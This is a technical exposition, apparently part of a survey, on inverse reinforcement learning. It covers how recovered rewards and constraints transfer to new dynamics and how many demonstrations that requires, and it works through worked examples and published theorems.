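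Part of the gap is unavoidable because the result covers every reward in the class and every possible new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient and worst-case, and leave to future work the necessary conditions that would show whether the bounds are tight. So a large ε is not evidence that a reward will transfer badly. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of experts than for predicting an actual loss.

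*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two later papers, relax the assumptions behind these constants. Neither requires every policy to visit every state. The second paper bounds the transfer loss using the curvature of the optimal value at the true reward, instead of the smallest curvature anywhere in the class. The learner therefore benefits if the true reward makes the experts fairly random. The exponential still appears in the paper's computable bound on how much data the learner needs before the guarantee applies.

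The papers also differ on experts that are not quite optimal. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, an expert error of ε_mis raises ε̂ by 4ε_mis when there are two experts. The theorem multiplies this increase by the same large constant as the rest of ε̂, and more data cannot remove it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the experts' behaviour in all the environments, in which case their errors add only a term proportional to their suboptimality. The assumption covers an expert whose β differs slightly from the learner's value, but not experts who each make a different mistake.

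### The windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle in a grid of 36 cells, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. The wind strength is the probability that, after the intended move, the wind pushes the agent one step further. One expert faces a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. With almost no wind, the two environments are nearly identical, and the second principal angle grows as the wind gets stronger.

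The experiment crossed four wind strengths (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1) with four amounts of data, from 10³ to 10⁶ trajectories per expert. Each trajectory had 100 steps. The experiment ran ten times, each time with a new true reward that gave +1 or −1 to ten random state-action pairs and zero to the rest. The experts used Shannon entropy with β = 0.3.

The learner started from a random reward. In each of 30,000 rounds, it computed the optimal policy for its current reward in each expert's environment and sampled 100 trajectories from each policy. It then lowered the reward on state-action pairs that these policies visited more often than the experts did, and raised it on those they visited less often. This procedure reduces the sum of the experts' suboptimalities. A theorem in the same paper gives numbers of demonstrations and rounds sufficient to reach a chosen ε̂.

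The researchers then trained agents on the recovered rewards in two new environments. The first had a south wind of strength 1. The second had no wind, but each action had the effect of a different one. For example, "right" moved the agent down and "up" moved it right.

The plots show the median over the ten repetitions, with a band from the 20th to the 80th percentile. More demonstrations and stronger wind between the experts each brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, measured up to a constant. Stronger wind also reduced the loss in both test environments, and the effect was larger with the shifted actions. This agrees with the theorem, at least in direction.

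When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on the learner's random initial reward. The learner's updates compare how often agents and experts use each state-action pair, and these comparisons contain almost no information about directions that are nearly shaping in both environments. The initial reward's components in those directions therefore stayed in the final reward. Running the algorithm for longer would remove them only slowly, and sampling noise could add further errors.

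The method also needed a lot of data. A million trajectories of 100 steps contain 100 million recorded choices per expert, in a problem with only 144 state-action pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, since the learner tries to match the observed frequencies, including their noise. They suggest restricting the class of rewards. The experiment limited the size of the rewards, but so loosely that the limit had practically no effect.

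The experiment does not isolate the angle completely, because stronger wind also changes how the experts behave and which cells they visit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varies the angles more directly. It uses sets of ten environments selected to have particular principal angles, with 20 states and five actions in each environment. When all ten had the same shaping subspace, a learner that saw the expert in only one of them did about as well as learners that saw it in several. As the environments became more diverse, extra demonstrations from a single environment helped less.

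## One expert and a new environment close to the first

A reward learned from one expert cannot be exactly right under every small change to the dynamics, but the resulting loss may be small. In the stay/switch machine with 10% faulty buttons, for example, the loss from using the reward log π was only about 0.001. Theorem 3.11 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bounds this loss for a single expert without constraints.

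Suppose that the expert's suboptimality under the recovered reward is at most ε̂. Let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the shaping subspaces of the old and the new dynamics. The recovered reward is then ε-transferable to the new dynamics with

ε = (2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}.

As before, D is the largest distance between two rewards in the learner's class, and η and σ are the constants from Lemma 3.6, which relates losses to distances between rewards.

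The first term comes from imperfect fit and shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from the change in dynamics, so no amount of data from the original environment reduces it. The learner can reduce it only by narrowing the class of rewards, which lowers D. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a bound with the same structure for learners that query an expert in several environments, where an irreducible bias remains outside the listed environments.

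The proof follows the error in the recovered reward from one environment to the other. By the lower half of the lemma, the part of the error perpendicular to the old shaping subspace has length at most √(2ε̂/σ). Changing the subspace can add at most sin θ_max times the length of the whole error, which is at most D. The upper half of the lemma turns the sum into a loss:

(D sin θ_max + √(2ε̂/σ))² / (2η).

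The theorem replaces this with a simpler expression that is up to four times larger.

For the stay/switch machine, take γ = 0.5, β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, so that D = 4 and η = 0.0625. If the learner fits the expert perfectly, only the second term remains. With buttons that are faulty 1% of the time, the theorem bounds the loss by 0.033, and the unsimplified version bounds it by 0.008. With 10% faults, the bounds are 3.5 and 0.88. The 3.5 bound is useless because no policy in this problem can lose more than about 2.7. When the true reward is 1 in state 1, the actual loss from the worst reward in the class that explains the expert is about 0.00005 with 1% faults and 0.005 with 10%.

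The guarantee is much weaker for a realistic fit because the first term contains σ. With 1% faults, the first term is larger than the second unless ε̂ is below about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

### Why the largest angle

With two experts, the bound used the second smallest angle, and a larger value was better for the learner. Here it is better for the largest angle to be small.

The learner cannot determine the part of the reward that lies in the old shaping subspace by watching one expert. Any error there that is also shaping in the new environment remains harmless, but the rest affects behaviour. The error can point in any direction within the old subspace, so a guarantee must cover the direction that makes the largest angle with the new shaping subspace.

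With two experts, the error must lie close to both shaping subspaces. Apart from constants, it can therefore be large only in the direction where the two subspaces are closest, and the second smallest angle between them measures how close they are there.

A problem with two states has only two angles, so the second smallest is also the largest. The machine with 10% faulty buttons makes an angle of 4.8 degrees with the original. An angle this small makes it a poor choice for a second expert but a fairly safe place to use a reward learned from the first expert.

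### Similar transition matrices

Proposition 3.9 bounds the largest angle by the distance between the old and new transition matrices P and P′:

sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1−γ) · √(n/k) · ‖P − P′‖,

where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and the norm is the spectral norm. So if the transition probabilities are close enough, the angle is small. The converse fails, since very different dynamics can share a shaping subspace.

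A sine never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information once its right side reaches 1. The table applies the bound to the original stay/switch machine and the one with 10% faults, whose matrices are 0.28 apart.

| γ | γ/(1−γ) | Bound on sin θ_max | Actual sin θ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.109 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 28 | 0.110 |

The bound is informative only for fault rates below 3.9% at γ = 0.9, and below 0.36% at γ = 0.99. It is more restrictive for larger problems. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the norm is 495, so the matrices have to be within about 0.002 of each other in that norm.

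The actual angle hardly changes in this example. The factor 1/(1−γ) enters the proof because a constant potential produces a shaping term only 1−γ times its size, and a small perturbation can rotate a short vector a lot. But constant functions belong to both shaping subspaces, so that direction does not rotate. In the stay/switch machine, no other potential produces a shaping term nearly as small relative to its own size.

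In other problems, the largest angle between the two environments does depend on the horizon. In one version of the farmer's problem, the weather never changes in the first environment, but in the new one, one of the two actions flips it with probability 1%. The largest angle is 0.6 degrees at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.99, it is 26 degrees, because a single flip affects the weather for the rest of a very long horizon. A farmer who plans that far ahead has good reason to care about a 1% chance of a flip, but the learner could not tell from the first environment whether the farmer likes rain.

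A learner who knows the new dynamics can compute the angle directly and doesn't need the proposition. This leaves the case where the learner has one new environment in mind but knows its dynamics only from data.

### One target known in advance

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The source environment, where the expert acts, and the target environment share states, actions and a reward, but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and regularization strength. The learner has n₁ recorded steps from the expert in the source and n₂ steps recorded in the target under any policy, all without rewards.

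Hao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity in the reward by adding an assumption. The learner picks an anchor policy and specifies its average reward in each state. In medicine, for instance, the anchor might be "no treatment", with a reward of zero. The assumption gives one equation per state, exactly enough to determine the one number per state that a single expert's behavior leaves undetermined.

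The result depends on the anchor being correct. If the learner in the stay/switch example assumes that "stay" earns nothing in either state, it recovers a reward of −1 for "switch" in state 1 and +1 for "switch" in state 2. This reward explains the expert perfectly, but if the buttons swap effects, an agent trained on it loses 0.41 under the true reward. The paper's guarantees do not cover this loss, because they measure errors against the anchored reward.

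The remaining statistical problem has two equations. The source equation determines the anchored reward from the expert's policy and the source transitions. The target equation is the soft Bellman equation with that reward, and its solution gives the target policy. The estimators select functions that nearly solve these equations on the data, using a second class of functions to test for remaining errors, or residuals.

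The "modular" method solves the source equation first and then treats the estimated reward as correct, so any residual from the first stage passes directly into the target equation. The "coupled" method solves both equations as a single minimax problem. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer. With limited data, Theorem 5.2 shows that coupling removes the first-order effect of the source residual, because near the solution a correction to the target equation cancels it. Errors in the estimated transitions affect both methods. The theorem also implies that coupling has no first-order advantage if the first stage solves its equation exactly on the data, which is possible with a small table of states.

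The guarantees require several kinds of coverage:

- The target data must include the state-action pairs that the best target policy would visit.
- The source data must include those that the anchor policy would visit.
- For the coupled method, the source data must also include the pairs that matter in the target.

Drivers on a closed test track, for example, may never meet the situations that a car faces in a city.

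Theorem 6.2 assumes finite function classes that contain the true solutions. For both methods, it bounds the squared error in the target's q-values by a constant over √n₁ plus a constant over √n₂, up to logarithms. The bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of that sum, so halving the loss bound takes sixteen times as much data. The constant grows as the target's regularization gets weaker and as the rarest action of its best policy gets rarer. The main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known and leaves its estimation to an extension.

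Hao and colleagues tested the methods in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They altered the clinical dynamics to create the target environment, and gave the learner 25,000 target episodes but as few as 2,500 expert episodes. The table shows results for 2,500 expert episodes and a target regularization strength of 0.05.

| Method | Squared error in target q-values | Squared error in target state values | Policy's loss |
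|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5.41 | 83.4 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 3.17 | 6.7 | 0.168 |

Coupling greatly improved the value estimates but improved the decisions by only about 2%. At two higher strengths, the loss fell by 4% and 1%. A third method, which starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction, also had a loss of 0.168, although its reward error was more than three times the modular method's. Good performance in one target is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the reward.

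### Choosing among the consistent rewards

A learner with no second expert and no trustworthy anchor must still act in the new environment. Theorem 3.11 applies to any consistent reward the learner finds. The learner can also choose deliberately among the consistent rewards, which matters even more for experts without entropy regularization because many more rewards explain their behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst loss in the new environment, where the worst loss is taken over all rewards consistent with the evidence. This worst loss also measures how far the evidence falls short of what the task requires.

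We apply the rule to the swapped stay/switch machine and keep the entropy bonus so that the numbers are comparable with the earlier ones. The table covers all rewards between −1 and 1 that explain the original expert.

| Choice | Probability of the button that originally led to state 1 | Worst loss | Loss under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Copying the expert | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
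| Reward anchored on "stay" | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The robust policy depends on the limits placed on the rewards. Without limits, every policy's worst loss would be infinite. The robust policy is also hard to compute in general, because finding the worst case requires maximizing a convex function.

The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore solves the easier problem of using demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how much better one given policy is than another. Its robust estimate is the midpoint of the range of differences allowed by the rewards consistent with this feedback. In a small simulated road problem, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. The worst-case error from picking an arbitrary consistent reward was 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough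 to determine which policy was better.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead minimizes the average loss over the consistent rewards. This is much easier because a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid.

Averaging over rewards requires choosing how to weight them. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies before the learner has seen any data, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli limit the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself. Each policy is then optimal for an equal share of the rewards in the original environment, although the shares may not be equal in the new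 one.

For an expert who always takes the same action in each state, the centroid, up to scaling, is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in states the expert visits. In states the expert never visits, it is one divided by the number of actions for every action. For an entropy-regularized expert, the centroid is log π, again up to scaling. By the formula from the section on unconstrained experts, the consistent rewards differ only in the choice of V. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so the terms with V average to zero and leave β log π.

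An agent trained on the reward β log π with the same entropy bonus copies the expert under any dynamics, as we saw earlier. Lazzati and Metelli plan without the bonus, so their agent looks ahead for chances to repeat the expert's actions. They tested the method in a grid where the new environment reversed the effects of the four arrow actions. The agent mostly repeated the expert's arrows, although these now moved it the opposite way.

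This is sensible if the expert cares about the actions themselves, but it can fail badly if the expert cares about the states they lead to. In the swapped stay/switch machine, an agent that plans with either centroid keeps pressing the old buttons and ends up in state 2 permanently. Without the entropy bonus, it earns an average of 0.25 under the true reward, when 0.75 is possible.

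## Moving a reward and a constraint together to new dynamics

A learner that keeps the constraint separate from the reward carries both to the new environment. The agent trained there can fail by earning less than the best policy that respects the true limit, or by exceeding that limit. Return alone does not reveal the second failure, because exceeding a limit often increases return. In the hazard example from the section on unknown constraints, action 2 gives a reward of 2 and leads to a hazard state with probability p, and the agent may spend at most 0.125 of its discounted time there. At p = 0.5, an agent that takes action 2 with probability 0.61 instead of the permitted 0.50 earns about 0.10 more regularized return than the best permitted policy.

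Unless a source is named, the bounds below are unpublished deductions from standard duality and the theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

### A correct constraint with a wrong reward

Suppose the learner knows the cost and the threshold exactly but has recovered r̂ instead of the true reward r. It enforces the constraint in the new (target) environment, so the agent can only lose return. Let μ* and μ̂ be the optimal occupancy measures there for r and r̂. The upper half of Lemma 3.6 still holds:

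loss ≤ d²/(2η),

where d is the length of r − r̂ perpendicular to the target's shaping subspace.

The earlier proof for unconstrained problems also applies to constrained ones, because it requires only an η-strongly convex regularizer f and a convex set of occupancy measures. Adding a limit on an average cost keeps the set convex.

For entropy, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) obtain η = β(1−γ)²ν_min. In the hazard example, the minimum state share ν_min is zero, because an agent that always takes action 1 never visits the hazard state. A cruder bound covers such cases. Since μ̂ is at least as good as μ* under r̂,

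loss ≤ (r − r̂)·(μ* − μ̂).

The right side is at most √2·d, because two occupancy measures are never more than √2 apart.

The lemma's lower bound fails when a constraint binds, because the rewards r and r + 100Ψ then lead to the same behaviour. A good fit to the expert therefore does not bound d, and transfer depends on whether the undetermined part of the reward has any effect under the target dynamics.

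### When the leftover is harmless

We write the recovered reward as r̂ = r + δΨ. If the constraint has multiplier ξ in the source environment, every δ ≥ −ξ is consistent with the expert.

A positive δ means that the learner overestimates how much the expert values what the constraint limits. The cruder bound then becomes

loss ≤ δ × (the slack that μ* leaves in the target).

If the constraint also binds in the target under the true reward, the slack is zero, so the leftover is harmless however large δ is.

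A negative δ means that the reward still contains part of the old penalty. By Corollary 4.10 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), this is harmless if the target's multiplier is at least |δ|, because the constraint then supplies the rest of the penalty. Otherwise the agent is too cautious, even if the constraint binds in the target under the true reward.

Both outcomes occur in the hazard example, where the multiplier is about 3.10 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 0.5. Suppose the learner always picks the smallest consistent reward, which includes the whole multiplier as a penalty on the hazard state. If it learns at p = 1 and moves to p = 0.5, the penalty of 3.10 is below the new multiplier, so the agent behaves optimally. If it learns at p = 0.5 and moves to p = 1, the penalty of 4 is too high, so the agent takes action 2 with probability 0.12 instead of 0.25 and loses about 0.23.

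At p = 0.25, the constraint is slack and any leftover penalty or bonus changes behaviour. With the penalty of 3.10, the agent takes action 2 with probability 0.77 instead of 0.88 and loses 0.023. With a bonus of 4 per hazard step (δ = 4), the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.015, compared with a bound of 0.06.

The recovered reward usually contains a shaping term u from the source as well. If δ ≥ 0 and the constraint binds in the target under the true reward, the loss is at most

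sin²θ_max · ‖u‖²/(2η),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two shaping subspaces. This matches the single-expert bound of the previous section for a perfect fit, with the leftover removed. It holds because r + δΨ has the same optimum as r in the target, and the agent's reward differs from r + δΨ only by u.

### Errors in the cost and the threshold

Suppose the reward is right, but the learned cost is wrong by up to e on each state-action pair. An occupancy measure sums to one, so every policy's average cost is also off by at most e, under any dynamics. An agent that satisfies the learned constraint therefore exceeds the true threshold by at most e. Any error in the learned threshold adds to this bound.

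The bound is exact if the learned cost is too low by e everywhere and the learned limit binds. If the error affects only a few states, the violation is smaller. For example, at p = 0.5, a learned cost of 0.9 instead of 1 per hazard step lets the agent spend 0.139 of its time in the hazard state, which is 0.014 over the limit.

The learner can stay within the true limit by lowering its own threshold by e. The best achievable return is a concave function of the threshold, with slope equal to the multiplier, so lowering the threshold by e reduces this return by at most e times the multiplier of the tightened problem. At p = 0.5, lowering the threshold from 0.125 to 0.115 raises the multiplier from 4 to 4.32. The bound on the loss is 0.043, and the actual loss is 0.042.

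If the learned cost is too high, it tightens the limit by up to another e. The total loss is then at most 2e times the multiplier of the problem with the learned cost and the lowered threshold.

An error in the reward adds its own term. The learner cannot compute the multiplier for the true reward, but it can bound it with the result of Ying and colleagues, as long as some policy satisfies the tightened constraint with slack z. If the true reward lies between −R and R and there are k actions, the combined bound is

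loss ≤ d²/(2η) + 2e(2R + β log k)/z,

and the agent never exceeds the true limit. If no policy leaves any slack, the tightened problem may have no solution at all.

The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. An agent that overvalues the constrained quantity will use all that the learned limit allows, so an error in the cost is more likely to cause a violation. A large positive δ is harmless under a correct binding constraint, but it leaves the agent with no incentive other than the constraint to stay below the limit.

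An error of at most e everywhere is also a strong assumption, because a single environment determines a cost only up to shaping. At p = 0.5, a cost of 0.5 for choosing action 2 restricts policies exactly as a cost of 1 per hazard step does. If the learner transfers the action cost to p = 1, it still allows action 2 with probability 0.5, and the agent then spends 0.25 of its time in the hazard state, twice the limit. More generally, suppose the learned cost differs from the true one by shaping with potential φ under the source dynamics, with the threshold adjusted to match. If the starting distribution stays the same, the violation in the target is at most γ times the largest change in the expected next value of φ between source and target.

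Underestimating costs is more dangerous than overestimating them, and some methods do it systematically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) finds that Bradley-Terry models, which convert people's choices between pairs of behaviours into numerical scores, underestimate risk because they do not capture the heavy tail of safety costs. Direct evidence about costs may also be scarce when the learner has no examples of unsafe behaviour, the setting that *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) studies.

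### Leaving the price in the reward

The alternative is to include the constraint in the reward as a fixed penalty and enforce no constraint in the target. The table compares this approach, using the penalty of 3.10 per hazard step from p = 1, with transferring the constraint alongside the correct reward. In the last row, the reward for action 2 is 4 instead of 2.

| Target | Hazard time, constraint transferred | Hazard time, price in the reward |
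|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| p = 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| p = 1, higher pay | 0.125 | 0.356 |

The agent with the fixed penalty exceeds the limit whenever the target's multiplier is higher than that penalty. At p = 0.5, each choice of action 2 leads to less hazard time, so the same penalty per hazard step deters the agent less. Raising the reward increases the multiplier to 5.10, and the agent spends almost three times the permitted share of its time in the hazard state. At p = 0.25, the penalty makes the agent too cautious, as before.

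The violation depends on how far the transferred multiplier ξ is from the target's multiplier ξ′. Strong convexity bounds the distance between two optimal occupancy measures, so the agent exceeds the cost limit by at most (ξ′ − ξ)·‖Ψ‖²/η, where ‖Ψ‖ is the length of the cost's component perpendicular to the target's shaping subspace. A learner needs ξ′ to compute this bound in advance, and if it could compute ξ′, it could update the multiplier instead.

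*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* also argues for keeping constraints separate. It states that inverse reinforcement learning provably cannot guarantee safety in its setting, where the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraints.

### Inferring costs or correcting rewards

Yue and colleagues compare the same two options for a learner that knows the reward. One infers a cost function, and the other infers a correction to the reward. Both then have to work in a target environment with a different reward and different dynamics. Only the final theorem on optimality uses entropy regularization.

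For the analysis of training data, the learner can query any state-action pair for a next state, together with an expert action in that state. It has to estimate the whole set of consistent solutions to within ε. Up to logarithms, with n states and k actions, the sufficient numbers of samples are

- 4γ²R²nk / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) for reward corrections,
- γ²σ²nk / ((1−γ)⁶ε²) for costs.

Here the constant σ grows when some actions are only slightly better or worse than the expert's under the known reward. Such near-ties make it harder to tell which unused actions need a cost. Yue and colleagues conclude that inferring costs takes 1/(1−γ)² times as much data, or 100 times as much at γ = 0.9. But both formulas are upper bounds, so the extra data may not be necessary.

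A reward correction that keeps the agent out of a forbidden cell can fail after transfer. In one of the paper's examples, a ten-cell grid has γ = 0.7 and a goal worth 10, and the direct route to the goal passes through a forbidden cell. A correction of −3 on that cell makes the direct route worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. In the target, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are noisy. With the same correction, the direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Theorem 5.3 gives general conditions for this failure, which require the changes in reward, dynamics and policy to outweigh the margin by which the correction discouraged the forbidden action.

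No such margin applies to an outright ban. Lemma 5.2 states that an inferred cost keeps the agent away from every state-action pair that was forbidden and would have earned more than the expert's choice in both environments. This guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that were unattractive in the source environment. The inferred cost need not penalize them, and a new reward could make them attractive.

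The proof also assumes that the inferred cost is positive on the forbidden pair itself. But the paper's description of the consistent costs only requires a higher expected total cost, which may come from a later state. If the new dynamics no longer lead to that state, the learned cost no longer forbids the pair. The hazard example has the same ambiguity, since the learner could assign the cost to either the action or the state.

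The paper's claim is weaker for limits on an average. Changing the target's reward does not alter the inferred cost, but new dynamics can still cause violations. In one grid with a limit of 0.015, the researchers raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The reward correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the inferred cost was safe at every value.

In another example, the inferred cost fails to transfer. Leaving out a common discount factor, the limit is 0.8 and each visit to a certain cell costs 1. The expert avoids the cell, which a learned cost of 0.85 also explains. In the target, the direct route enters the cell with probability 0.9, so its average cost is 0.765 under the learned cost, which is within the limit, but 0.9 under the true cost, which exceeds it. The paper's description of consistent costs also requires a deterministic expert when the limit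 is on an average, so it does not cover entropy-regularized experts.

Theorem 5.7 adds entropy and adapts the single-expert bound of the previous section to costs. It bounds a regularized loss in the target by

(2/η) · max{d₁² sin²θ_max/2, 2ε₁/σ_R},

where d₁ is the distance between the inferred and true costs up to target shaping, ε₁ measures the fit under the source dynamics, and σ_R is the constant from the lower half of Lemma 3.6.

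The printed proof has gaps. The two penalized rewards differ by the target's multiplier times the error in the cost, but d₁ omits the multiplier. The step from one shaping subspace to the other also requires the full length of that error, including the part that is shaping in the target. Replacing d₁ with the multiplier times this full length and removing the division by 2 inside the maximum repairs the inequality.

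Even then, the theorem measures how suboptimal the correctly constrained policy is under the inferred cost, at a fixed multiplier, and doesn't bound violations. The paper presents this as a result for hard constraints, but no finite multiplier makes an entropy-regularized agent obey a ban, as the section on binding constraints explained, so the theorem is better read as a result about fixed penalties.

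The main experiments used four grids of 49 cells. The chance of a random move was 5% in the source and 10% in the target, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 in the source to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four targets. The reward correction converged faster in the source but led to unsafe policies in the targets. With the inferred costs, violations fell to zero and the agent's reward approached the expert's.

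Much of this difference may come from the scale of the rewards. All of the reward in these grids is at the goal, so each target reward is a multiple of the source reward. Multiplying the correction by the same factor would have cancelled that change and left only the extra noise. Reward scale is less likely to explain the results of a test on a simulated two-legged robot, where the target rewards were only 1.1 times the source rewards and the observations had some added noise. The reward correction still failed to prevent violations, and the inferred cost transferred better, but the test used only three random seeds.

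## How many demonstrations are needed, and under which dynamics

When experts are known only from demonstrations, the transfer theorems assume a reward that fits those experts to within a margin ε̂. The learner can obtain such a reward by recording enough demonstrations. The number needed depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the behaviour or recover the reward, and on the environments in which the experts acted.

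### Constrained inference from recorded trajectories

Theorem 5.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) covers one expert with known constraints, which may bind. The reward is a weighted sum of d features. No feature exceeds R in absolute value, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For the recovered policy to lose at most ε under the true reward, with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to record

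N = 32R² log(2d/δ)/ε² trajectories of log(8R/ε)/log(1/γ) steps each,

with both numbers rounded up. For R = 1, d = 36, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,200 × log 1,440, or 23,272 trajectories. If γ is 0.9, each one needs 42 steps.

A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Let e be the largest error in the estimated discounted average of any feature. If we swap the minimum and the maximum in the inverse problem, the learner's occupancy measure μ̂ minimizes its largest feature mismatch with the data, plus f(μ̂). The expert's own μᴱ is a feasible candidate with a mismatch of at most e, so

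mismatch(μ̂) + f(μ̂) ≤ e + f(μᴱ).

Because the weights are bounded, the expert can earn at most mismatch(μ̂) + e more reward than the learner. Combining the two inequalities bounds the loss by 2e. The error e comes from sampling and from cutting the trajectories short, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling part. The formula gives somewhat more trajectories than this argument needs, since about 10,300 of the same length are enough.

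The constraint doesn't change the number of demonstrations needed, because the argument works for any convex set of feasible occupancy measures. The learner also enforces the constraint itself, so its policy satisfies it even if the data are poor. The argument requires f to be strictly convex, because otherwise the zero reward can solve the inverse problem. The printed theorem omits this condition.

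The theorem guarantees how the learner behaves, but not that it recovers the true reward. In the capped two-action example, reward gaps of 2 and 50 both reproduce the expert exactly while the cap applies, so both satisfy the guarantee with zero loss. No number of demonstrations under that cap could distinguish them.

Even the guarantee on behaviour is loose at this sample size. With entropy regularization, the theorem also shows that the total difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √(2ε/β). For ε = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.45. If there are two actions, each probability can therefore be off by 0.22 on average. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 9.3 million trajectories.

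Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theorem in their grid of 36 cells, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps each. They repeated every run with ten independent sets of demonstrations. The theorem's bound on the loss is 4.8 for 10 trajectories, which is more than any policy in this grid can lose, and 0.15 for 10,000 trajectories.

The error in the policy shrank towards zero with more data when inference was constrained. It stayed large under unconstrained inference, probably because the bounded reward class did not include the penalties needed to replace the constraints.

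The error in the reward depended more on the reward class than on the treatment of constraints. One class limited the sum of the absolute weights to 1, and the other limited the length of the weight vector to 1/√2. The first class gave a much smaller error, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to its preference for sparse rewards. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere.

The limits also fit this reward exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1/√2. A learner that adds a bonus for the restricted cells will exceed the first limit, even if it lowers all the rewards by a constant to compensate, but it can stay within the second. The first class therefore removes the ambiguity that the binding constraints create, but only because its limit was chosen to match the true reward. A learner who doesn't know the size of that reward couldn't set the limit this way.

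### Several experts

Theorem 4.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) covers K unconstrained experts who share a reward and act under different dynamics. It concerns the algorithm from the windy-grid experiment, which minimizes the sum of the experts' suboptimalities. Each suboptimality is nonnegative, so if the sum is at most ε̂, each expert is optimal to within ε̂.

In each round, the algorithm subtracts each expert's estimated occupancy measure from that of an agent trained on the current reward, and sums the differences over the environments. This sum estimates the gradient of the objective, because raising the reward on a state-action pair benefits an agent in proportion to how often it visits that pair. The algorithm then moves the reward a small step in the opposite direction and, if the result falls outside the allowed class, replaces it with the nearest reward in the class. After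 the last round, it returns the average of the rewards from all rounds. Because the objective is convex, its value at this average is no higher than its average value over the rounds.

For n states, k actions and failure probability δ, the theorem requires the following numbers, up to constant factors:

- K log(nk/δ)/ε̂² demonstrations from each expert
- K²/ε̂² rounds
- K log(Knk/(δε̂))/ε̂² sampled trajectories per environment in every round

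The number of demonstrations needed per expert grows with K rather than K², because independent errors from different experts partly cancel. For two experts in a grid with 36 cells and four actions, with ε̂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give 160,000 demonstrations per expert and 40,000 rounds. The learner would also have to simulate about 20 billion trajectories, which takes computing time but no expert time. The windy-grid experiment used only 100 simulated trajectories per environment and round.

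The larger difficulty is that ε̂ must be very small. For the original and swapped stay/switch machines, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 in every new environment required both experts to be optimal to within about two billionths. With this value, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁸ demonstrations from each expert. The number is so large because it multiplies two worst-case bounds, one on how well the reward fits given the data and one on how well it transfers given the fit.

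### From 1/√n to 1/n

The errors in both theorems shrink like 1/√n, where n is now the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a faster rate of 1/n for the loss by taking the curvature of the problem into account.

In a single state with two actions, β = 1 and a reward gap of g, the expert chooses the better action with probability p = e^g/(1 + e^g). If the worse action earns zero reward, the best achievable value is log(1 + e^g). The first derivative of this value with respect to g is p, and the second derivative, its curvature, is p(1−p). The curvature therefore measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a change in the reward.

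After n recorded choices, the estimate of g has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1−p)). The loss from a small error in g is half the curvature times the squared error. The curvature is p(1−p), so it cancels, and the average loss is 1/(2n). For a gap of 2 and 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.098 and the average loss is 0.0005.

This cancellation helps with behaviour, but the learner still estimates the reward badly where curvature is low. Those errors can lead to poor behaviour in another environment where the curvature is high.

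The formula also fails if n is too small. With a gap of 10, the expert takes the worse action once in about 22,000 choices, so a sample of 1,000 would probably not include that action. A general theorem needs a minimum sample size, large enough that the estimate falls where the curvature is close to its value at the true reward. The proof relies on a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how quickly the curvature can change relative to its size. In the example, the curvature changes by at most a factor of e when the gap changes by 1.

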